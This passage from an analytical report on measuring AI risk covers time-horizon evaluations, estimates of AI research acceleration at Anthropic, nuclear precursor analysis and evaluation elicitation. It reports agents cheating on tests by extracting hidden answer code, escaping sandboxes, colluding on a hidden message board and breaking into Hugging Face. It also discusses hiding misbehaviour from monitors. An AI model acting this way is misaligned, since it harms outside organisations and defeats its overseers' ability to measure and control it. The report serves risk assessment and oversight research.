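Time horizons saturate in a different way. To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which is why the upper end of its interval was so high. In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that it could not reliably measure anything longer with its current tasks. Such a lower bound is enough to rule out a weak model, but METR cannot use it to tell whether the next model is slightly better or ten times better.

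Cheating made the problem worse a month later. METR (2026) defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. It detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate for Sol depended on how it treated these runs.

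| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

A risk model should account for whether Sol could have done these tasks without cheating, but none of the ways of scoring the runs shows this. Counting the runs as failures assumes that it could not, while counting them as successes treats finding a loophole as research skill. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that discarding them removes some of the most informative tasks. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks would be better, though METR would need more time and Sol might find new loopholes.

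METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. That was sensible with the evidence it had, but it meant assuming that Sol was near the trend, which the test was meant to check.

METR has since updated its tests. In a post of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its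 staff considered none of them useful. Deciding what to test is part of research, so a long horizon on well-specified tasks may overstate how much research AI can take over.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic measures the second step by the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the company put this share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and no outside group has published a check of them.

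The other measures of AI's contribution are weaker. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day as they once had, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In informal Slack polls in October, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

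Such estimates are easy to misread. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim means Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour without it, which Redwood thinks very unlikely. METR (2026) had already found in May that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are poor judges of their own speed-up.

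Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, research overall could speed up by much less. For example, AI might make 55% of the research process 12 times as fast and leave the other 45%, such as waiting for training runs, unchanged. The whole process would then take 0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.50 of the original time, making it about twice as fast.

### Whether progress has doubled

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at this kind of doubling. As 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains, the company would cross it once AI let its researchers achieve in a single year what used to take them two. By then, Anthropic plans to have better protection against theft of its models and close monitoring of its own AI development.

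In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

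Claude's share of the research rose from under 1% to 26% while Anthropic still judged that the rate of progress had not doubled. This is partly arithmetic. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everyone else worked at the old speed, the research would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. AI also helps with the work that people lead, and staff told METR that most of the gain came from this help. Claude's share can therefore jump with little effect on the rate of progress, which could also double while the share is still small. The share is a better indicator of delegation, and so of weaker oversight, while the rate of progress is a better indicator of adaptation lag.

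Anthropic's August conclusion was a close call, and later evidence shifted it. Researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

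The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. These scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may also make the later rise look steeper than it was.

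METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which matches 2 to the power of 0.8. Raising METR's range of 1.3 to 3 to the same power gives 1.2 to 2.4. If the threshold counts only AI's contribution, the data do not show whether Anthropic has crossed it.

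Anthropic nevertheless declared the threshold met in a stock market filing of 10 November, citing "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In the documentation for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Both statements can be true, because the documentation is about one model and the filing is about where the research is heading. Acting on the forecast makes sense if the safeguards take months to build, but it makes the update rule hard for outsiders to predict.

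OpenAI's safety framework sets a higher bar. Its "Critical" level for self-improvement includes a generational model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. This fivefold speed-up is above the upper end of METR's range for Anthropic, and METR judged in June that Sol did not reach the Critical level. A company can measure the time between generations fairly easily, but only after the new generation has arrived, so this test is a lagging indicator of the speed-up.

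Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence on Anthropic. The company redacted most of what METR found most informative, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR's access depends on the company's cooperation. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. If he is right, publishing the best indicator of this risk would increase the risk. A regulator could read the full report in confidence, which would meet his objection and still give someone outside the company the data.

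### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

Progress can double in speed without continuing to accelerate. Each generation of models may speed up research, but the next improvement may also be harder to find. Suppose that each generation needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If each new model also makes research 1.3 times as fast, the gap between generations grows by 15% each time and progress slows down. If it makes research 1.8 times as fast, the gap shrinks by 17% each time. Starting from six months, the gaps would be 6, 5, 4.2, 3.5 and so on, and even an endless series of them would add up to only three years. Something, such as a shortage of computing power, would have to break this pattern before then.

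A single estimate of today's speed cannot show which case applies. Analysts would need to know how much each new model adds to the speed of research, and how quickly the research gets harder. According to Brinsa, evidence from models that Anthropic had not yet released favoured a lasting change in the trend over a single jump, but a lasting change could mean a constant doubled rate. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power for the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

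Forecasters reacted differently to the same findings. Lifland and colleagues all now expect that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The one who had expected it soonest had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Mowshowitz changed his view only slightly, because he had already expected something similar.

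Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses different data, the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's AI completes 80% of the time. He reports that this length grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. His case is strongest for research that nobody can score automatically. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, also warns that the acceleration it measured may not extend to tasks where correctness is hard to verify. Naam and Epoch AI could both be right about different kinds of work. If so, the feedback depends on how much of AI research consists of tasks with checkable answers, and nobody has published a good estimate of that.

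### Measuring whether oversight keeps up

The last step of the pathway, from faster research to harm, has no established indicator. A company could record how long its safety tests take and how long each model is in use before the next one replaces it. If testing takes two months and a new model arrives every six, testers have four months to spare. If a new model arrives every three months, they have one. These records would show how much time testers are losing, but they would miss a decline in how well staff understand the work that agents do.

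Counts of detected misbehaviour would be an obvious addition, since a company with good oversight should catch some. METR was partly reassured by the detected incidents involving Sol, including attempts to conceal misbehaviour, because they suggested that OpenAI's monitoring worked. It added that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in the count could therefore mean either that the models behave better or that the monitors catch less. A company could tell these apart by planting known cases of misbehaviour and measuring how many its monitors find. If they caught 80% of the planted cases last year and 40% this year, 20 detected incidents in each year would suggest that real incidents rose from about 25 to about 50, provided that the planted cases were as hard to spot as the real ones.

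## Incidents as evidence: nuclear precursors and the AI agent breaches of 2026

A count of incidents gives a trivial slip the same weight as a near-disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a risk model to weigh incidents by severity. In its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, analysts calculate how close events at working power plants came to damaging the reactor core when they stopped short of an accident.

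The idea for the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme came from critics of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a review committee urged the agency in 1978 to use more data from real operations and to analyse possible accident sequences as they turned up. After an accident damaged the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in 1979, an inquiry called on the whole industry to evaluate its operating experience systematically, and the NRC set up the programme in response.

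### How an event enters a plant's risk model

The law requires plant owners to report certain events to the NRC. A contractor, the Idaho National Laboratory, reads 100 to 200 of these reports in full each year and compares them with a list of warning signs, such as a failed safety system or an emergency shutdown with complications. This screens out about 85% of the reports. For the rest, an analyst can often show with a simple, pessimistic calculation that the event was minor.

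The events that remain get a detailed analysis. The NRC has its own risk model of each plant, built from event trees and fault trees, and the NRC (1999) describes the central step as mapping the observed failures onto accident sequences in that model. The analyst works roughly as follows:

1. Compare the event with the model, and change the model if it cannot represent what happened.
2. Mark whatever failed as failed, and leave everything else at its usual chance of failing.
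3. Calculate the chance of core damage, first ignoring repairs and then allowing for the ones that staff could have made.
4. Check the sequences that contribute most for mistakes, and vary the uncertain assumptions.

A second analyst and a manager review the result. If the event counts as a precursor, the plant's owner has 30 days to comment.

The calculation takes one of two forms. If equipment was broken but nothing happened that required it, the analyst calculates how much the chance of core damage rose while it was broken. If something did happen, such as the plant losing its connection to the electricity grid, the analyst calculates the chance of core damage given that event. When both apply, the analyst uses the higher figure.

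An invented plant shows the difference. Its core suffers damage only if the grid connection fails (a 5% chance each year), both backup generators fail (4% each), and staff do not restore power in time (10%). Assuming that these are independent:

- in a normal year: 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 8 in a million
- if one generator was broken for three months: 0.25 × 0.05 × 1 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 50 in a million, minus the 2 in a million that any three months carry, which gives a rise of 48 in a million
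- if a storm cuts the grid connection and one generator fails: 1 × 1 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 4,000 in a million

The broken generator is the same in both cases, but the storm makes the event more than 80 times as serious.

An event is a precursor if the figure is at least one in a million. The NRC uses a higher threshold for some events that shut down a reactor, so that routine shutdowns do not count. At one in 10,000 an event becomes an important precursor, and at one in 1,000 a significant one, which the NRC must include in its reports to Congress. The invented storm would be significant. Something similar happened at the Catawba 2 reactor in 1996, when a transformer shorted out in a storm and a faulty breaker kept one backup generator from supplying power for almost two and a half hours. The NRC estimated the chance of core damage at 0.2%.

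The best-known precursor involved no such emergency. According to the NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shut down in February 2002 to refuel and to inspect the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. The nozzles had cracked and leaked, and there was a cavity in the lid. The NRC analysed this damage together with two faults discovered on other dates. Debris might have clogged a sump, and emergency pumps might have failed when recirculating water. The NRC estimated that together the faults had raised the chance of core damage by 6 in 1,000, six times the cut-off for a significant precursor. The US Government Accountability Office (2004) called the incident the most serious safety issue for the industry since Three Mile Island. Its report includes a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid that a resident inspector received during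 the 2000 refuelling, two years before the cavity was found.

Davis-Besse shows why the programme needs to analyse overlapping faults. Losing one pump may matter little while another works, so analysts look for periods when two pieces of equipment were out of action together and calculate the risk for those periods separately. They may have to search a year of other reports from the same plant to find these periods.

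The programme has all four parts of an explicit link. The step is a component or system in the plant's model, and the indicator is the event report. The mapping sets the failed component's chance of failure to 100%, and the update rule recomputes the chance of core damage. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* web page leads to a public database of every precursor since the programme began. One NRC report counted 149 precursors in a decade, and the list of significant precursors up to July 2024 ends with Davis-Besse.

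The programme may also miss some overlapping failures, because plants do not usually have to report the failure of one part in a system with spares. It leaves out security events too. This matters for AI because an agent trying to leave its test environment may look for another way out each time one closes, whereas a worn valve fails at a steady rate.

### What the 2026 breaches were evidence of

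In July 2026, OpenAI agents got online during tests of their hacking ability, although they were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other. They worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in search of answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, an OpenAI security alert set off an investigation on 19 July, and OpenAI linked the alert to the break-in the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and was told they no longer worked.

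The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The same outside partner had built the tests in all four cases. The UK AI Security Institute separately reported an incident in its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.

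These incidents are relevant to a pathway in which an AI agent escapes its controls, enters other people's systems, and does serious damage before anyone stops it.

| Step | OpenAI agents | Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| The test environment fails to hold the agent | The agents exploited flaws in it | A misconfiguration left it open |
| The agent enters systems it has no right to enter | Some agents noted that this was probably unauthorised, and carried on | The models had been told it was a simulation |
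| Nobody stops the agent | One team saw signs in late May, but the investigation that exposed the agents began on 19 July | Anthropic found the January incident in August |

The two companies' incidents provide similar evidence about containment but different evidence about propensity. An agent that attacks a server it knows belongs to a real company has ignored a limit, but an agent that believes the server is part of an exercise may not have, unless it noticed signs that the server was real. Recording all these incidents in a risk model as "agent attacks outsider" would lose that distinction.

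Some OpenAI agents read the others' messages, concluded that the activity was unethical and declined to take part. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent told it to. An agent's chance of taking unauthorised actions therefore depends partly on what other agents are doing, and multiplying separate probabilities for each agent would leave out this influence.

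At least some of these steps were in published risk assessments before July. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of "rogue deployment" by agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) covered the containment step with real cases. Its examples of what METR calls overreach include breaking out of sandboxes (isolated test environments) and using exploits to reach the internet.

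The risk report that Anthropic published in February names eight pathways. The two closest to the July breach are "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation", in which a model copies itself out of the company, and "persistent rogue internal deployment". An agent on either pathway would have to get past its controls, as the OpenAI agents did. The other six concern sabotage, hidden flaws in code, poisoned training data, and interference with other AI developers or governments. None of the eight ends with agents breaking into an unrelated company to do better on a test, as happened in July.

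An agent can reach that ending without a long-term plan if its task is hard and its containment is weak. OpenAI's figures suggest that the difficulty of the task mattered. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved, since (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) = 47. A developer could count the apparently impossible tasks in a test before running it, which would make the count a leading indicator for this pathway.

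### What changed afterwards

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. When it published its account on 26 August, its largest planned run was still on hold. It also changed its rules:

- For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all training and tests that let it use tools. For models of Astra's class, this extends to ordinary use with tools.
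- After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
- New escalation rules set out which teams must respond, who can stop a run, and who can approve a restart.

The third change addresses a failure that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, heavy agent activity brought down an internal service. The security team fixed the flaws it knew about and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the agents' message board. The people in charge did not know about the board, so OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board. As at Davis-Besse, people saw the warning sign but did not work out what it meant.

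These rules specify when to stop a run. They are a sensible response, but OpenAI published them without an estimate of how likely a similar breach was before July or is now, so a reader cannot tell whether the new safeguards cut the risk by half or by 99%.

Anthropic used the incidents to change its tests. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the company has widened its alignment testing, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, to include impossible tasks and "scenarios modeled on real incidents". Here incidents are the basis for new evaluations, whereas most of the risk models above use evaluations to produce their estimates. Both approaches are useful, and a test based on an incident at least covers a step known to be possible.

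### Anthropic's risk rating

Anthropic also publishes a rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. The system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's published account of the model's tests and risks, is dated 24 July and relies on a rating of "very low". The rating rose to "low" in the card for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September. Anthropic disclosed its own breaches between those dates, and they are the obvious explanation for the rise.

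Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 takes its rating from Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, and reports no new concerning alignment properties. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the risk as one that "remains" low, "as set out in our August 2026 Risk Report", and gives no incident as a reason. The rating had already changed in August, and the September card repeated it.

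Anthropic published its August report two weeks after disclosing its first three incidents. The report raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", according to the rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, says that Anthropic's report cites recent internal cyber incidents. The incidents were therefore likely part of the evidence for the higher rating, but an AI system wrote the entry's summary, and Anthropic may have cited the incidents without changing the rating because of them.

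There are other possible explanations. The OECD's summary also mentions an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic had already raised its estimate of the risk by spring 2026, when a risk assessment put it at "very low, but higher than" it had been for earlier models, after seeing a model willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. The two ratings were also close enough to be confused. The card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 first gave the risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in the body, and Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June.

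Incidents could serve as evidence in the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The section argues from eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably stop catastrophic harm from it. Sandboxing during training and evaluation is one of the safeguards, so an open sandbox counts against the claim about safeguards. An agent that knowingly attacks an outsider counts against the claim about known misalignment. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes this section as more formal than the report's other two risk models, which cover automated research and chemical and biological weapons. An explicit link between incidents and the risk rating would specify which claims the breaches weakened and how much the claims must weaken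 before the wording of the overall rating changes.

The NRC attaches numbers to similar words. When its inspectors find a fault at a plant, "very low" significance means the fault raised the chance of core damage by less than one in a million. "Low to moderate" means an increase of between one and ten in a million, and the next two levels each start at ten times the threshold of the one below. Analysts who disagree about a fault still know that moving it up a level means a tenfold difference. The summary of the Opus 5.5 card gives no figure for "low".

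The August report also contains a clearer case of a failure changing a rating. According to rud.is, Anthropic revised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons for the worse after disclosing that a gap in its safety classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months. This closely resembles the NRC's broken-generator case, in which a barrier is out of service for a known period without an accident. If Anthropic also knew how many dangerous requests arrived in those months and how many got through, it could calculate how much the gap added to the risk.

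### Putting the Hugging Face breach through the nuclear method

Analysts would need an endpoint before they could score the July breach as the NRC scores a precursor. The nuclear endpoint, core damage, is well defined, and nuclear engineers agree on the need to prevent it even though it may hurt nobody. AI has no accepted equivalent. It could be an agent that runs outside its developer's control and that nobody can shut down, or a set amount of damage to outsiders. The breach would score differently on each, because the agents got deep into other companies' systems but OpenAI could still stop them.

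Analysts would then need to estimate the chance that each remaining barrier fails. Suppose three barriers remain after the break-in: someone notices before the agents reach a system that people's safety depends on, the agents do no damage there, and the operators recover in time. One analyst might estimate that these fail 10%, 10% and 50% of the time, which gives a 0.5% chance of serious harm. Another might choose 1%, 1% and 10%, which gives 0.001%. Both sets of guesses are invented but defensible, and their results differ by a factor of 500. Under the NRC's cut-offs, the first result would be a significant precursor and the second a minor one.

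OpenAI has published two findings that would help. First, its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test when it used the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. Second, its monitors for written reasoning were not running on the tests, and the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The second finding probably overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI improved their ability to spot this kind of behaviour during the investigation. A risk model needs a measure of their performance on the next, different breach.

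Overlapping faults also matter. The sandbox had a hole for most of the 54 days between 26 May, when an agent first reached the internet without permission, and 19 July. During the July tests, monitors were also missing and safeguards were reduced. Under the NRC's method, analysts would work out how long each barrier was down and treat the overlaps separately. Doing this for AI would require logs of every safeguard in every test environment, including during tests in which nothing went wrong.

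METR scores agent incidents on two scales, overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its limits, and deceptiveness, which is what it did to avoid detection. These are sensible measures of propensity, but they do not measure closeness to harm. An agent that lies about a trivial file may score high on deceptiveness even if several safeguards still stood between it and any damage. The near-accident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, by contrast, involved no intent.

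### Near misses, exposure and disclosure

To calculate an incident rate, analysts need the number of incidents and the number of opportunities for one to occur. The incident count depends heavily on how hard anyone looks. Anthropic's count went from zero to three to four in about two months because it searched its records and then found records it had missed. In at least one case, the behaviour had happened months earlier. An outsider who plotted these incidents by disclosure date would see what looked like a sudden outbreak of breaches in summer 2026.

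Anthropic has also published figures for the number of opportunities. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which the company believed that Claude could have reached the internet. Later it searched about 481 million, including many tests unrelated to hacking and much of its training. A first scan for signs of internet access passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review, which found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The choice of denominator changes the rate enormously:

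- 3 incidents in 141,000 transcripts: about 1 in 47,000
- 4 incidents in 481 million transcripts: about 1 in 120 million

Neither figure is quite right. The first left out some runs that had internet access, and the second includes millions in which the agent had no reason to attack anything. Even if 141,000 were correct, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate, given three incidents, would run from about 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000. That interval assumes the incidents were independent, but all three involved the same partner's tests. They may mostly reflect how often that partner misconfigured a network, and that rate should fall once the partner has fixed the problem.

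The NRC knows which nuclear plants are running, and their owners must report specified events to it. Comparable duties for AI developers have only begun to appear, such as those in the EU's Code of Practice, and much of what outsiders know comes from information companies choose to publish. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers, to find out what drove the agents and how training produced it.

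Even the investigations that took place were limited. OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages. However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The first message that an OpenAI agent left for others dates from 12 May, so the missed warnings fell outside their remit. A reader commenting on METR and Redwood's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* praised the work but wanted a neutral body to have the access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets, by law if necessary. The NRC's precursor programme has some of that independence. The NRC's commissioners insisted in 1998 that the review of operating events remain separate from licensing, and plant owners comment on an analysis after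 the NRC has done it.

Public incident collections cannot fill the gap, because their counts depend on what companies disclose. For example, the OECD's monitor of incidents and hazards has an entry on Anthropic's August report whose subject is the report's publication. A company that discloses more can therefore end up with more entries than one that discloses little. This makes the count a poor key risk indicator, since a developer could improve its figures by publishing less.

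### Whether a past incident applies to a new product

An incident in one system is evidence about another only if the two systems are alike in relevant ways. The NRC handles this by running each event through the model of the plant where it happened. AI developers and their customers have to judge whether a failure in one system could recur in another, and Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, try to make that judgement systematic. Their tool takes a description of a planned AI product and returns the five most relevant past incidents from 2,034 in the public collection AIAAIC. For comparison, they gathered 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website where companies launch new software.

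GPT-4o sorts every product and incident by eight features: the technology, the type of model, the field of use, where it runs, its scale, its users, how people interact with it, and what it produces. RiskLens then gives each pairing of a product with an incident a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + β₈m₈ + βₜ × s + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident share that feature and 0 if they do not. The similarity between the two written descriptions is s, the βs are weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. If each match had a weight of 0.5, the text similarity were 0.6 with a weight of 2, and b were −3, an incident with five matches would score 0.67 and one with three would score 0.43. RiskLens learns its actual weights from 50,000 pairs that GPT-4o rated for relevance on six scales. A language model then writes scenarios of how a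 similar failure could occur in the product, and the tool shows ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, which the user can change.

Tang and colleagues compared RiskLens's recommendations with those of a generic baseline, and a language model preferred the RiskLens list in 86.2% of pairs. For products launched later, the figure was 85.3%. These are good results for relevance as judged by a language model. But a language model also supplied the training ratings, so the judge and the rater may miss the same things, and the human check covered only a sample. Nobody has tested whether the incidents RiskLens ranks highest are the ones that later happen to the product, and a risk model would need that evidence.

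The study with 21 people familiar with AI is more informative for risk modelling. The participants identified considerations missing from the eight features, and Tang and colleagues added 13 more features, including vulnerable groups, the legal setting and existing safeguards. After retraining, the language model chose the expanded version over the baseline in 91.4% of pairs, although the judging criteria had also changed to reflect the participants' views.

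The risk of an incident like the Hugging Face breach depends heavily on existing safeguards. A customer's use of an OpenAI model as a coding agent may resemble the breach in technology, type of model and much else, but OpenAI's comparison suggests that the ordinary product software cuts the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold in the test that led to the breach. A similar incident could still happen to the customer, but it is much less likely as long as those safeguards stay in place.

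RiskLens scores relevance and leaves that discount to the user. Its likelihood rating reflects how plausible a similar failure is and doesn't count how many comparable products ran without one. Such a count could be misleading if it relied on RiskLens's own data. The first collection, covering 18 months to October 2024, has 346 incidents and 9,688 products. The second, covering the next 20 months, has 1,688 incidents and 755 new products. Dividing incidents by products would suggest that the rate rose more than sixtyfold, but the fall in the number of products probably has more to do with how the team collected them than with how many were launched.

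## Evaluations that misstate what a deployed model can or will do

Evaluation scores, like incident counts, depend on how thoroughly people look. A developer can choose the right step in the risk model, the right test and the right rule for turning a score into a probability, and still misjudge the risk because the score doesn't reflect what the deployed model can or will do. The testers may have failed to elicit the model's best performance, the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently, or the developer may have released something other than what the testers examined.

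The fraud chain shows how large the error can be. The original calculation assumed that a model capable of sustained deception passes the test 90% of the time, so a fail cut the probability that the model was capable from 20% to 3.4%. Suppose instead that the testers give the model vague instructions and too little time, and a capable model passes only 60% of the time. A model that is not capable still passes 30% of the time. After a fail:

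- chance of a fail: 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.08 + 0.56 = 0.64
- chance that the model is capable, given the fail: 0.08 ÷ 0.64 = 0.125

| How often a capable model passes | Chance it is capable, after a fail | Successful frauds per 100 attempts, after a fail | Chance it is capable, after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 43% |
| 60% | 12.5% | 4.1 | 33% |
| 30% | 20% | 5.0 | 20% |

An analyst who still assumed 90% would report 2.9 frauds after a fail, when the right figure was 4.1. The weaker test also makes a pass more informative than a fail. At 90%, a fail was seven times as likely from an incapable model as from a capable one. At 60%, it is only 1.75 times as likely, while a pass is still twice as likely from a capable model as from an incapable one. How much a low score should reassure developers therefore depends heavily on how often a capable model passes, which they rarely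 know because measuring it would require a model already known to be capable.

### Too little effort in testing

Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance. It includes choosing the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing power that the model may use. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits these choices describes only a test setup.

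The harness, the software that feeds a model its instructions, tools and memory, can matter more than the choice of model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases in which researchers changed only the harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one and 34% with another, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study that shows the same effect in an older model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the tasks in a software engineering benchmark with little elicitation and 62.2% with more.

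Other comparisons find much smaller gaps. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) tested three harnesses with two models, and the pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared a general-purpose harness with the one associated with each model's family. DeepSeek gained 4.4 points from its own harness, but GLM lost 6.8. A tester therefore cannot correct a weak result by adding a standard number of points.

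The effect of computing power is more regular, at least for hacking. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that the strongest models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks rises from about 2 hours to 14 when the limit on each attempt goes from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. AISI also found that agents need more compute for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which often matter most to a risk model. No model completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

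Low token limits can understate how fast capabilities are improving as well as their current level, because newer models make better use of extra compute. For models released over the past year, AISI estimates a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer who used the 2.5-million-token tests to forecast when a model would reach a threshold would predict too late a date.

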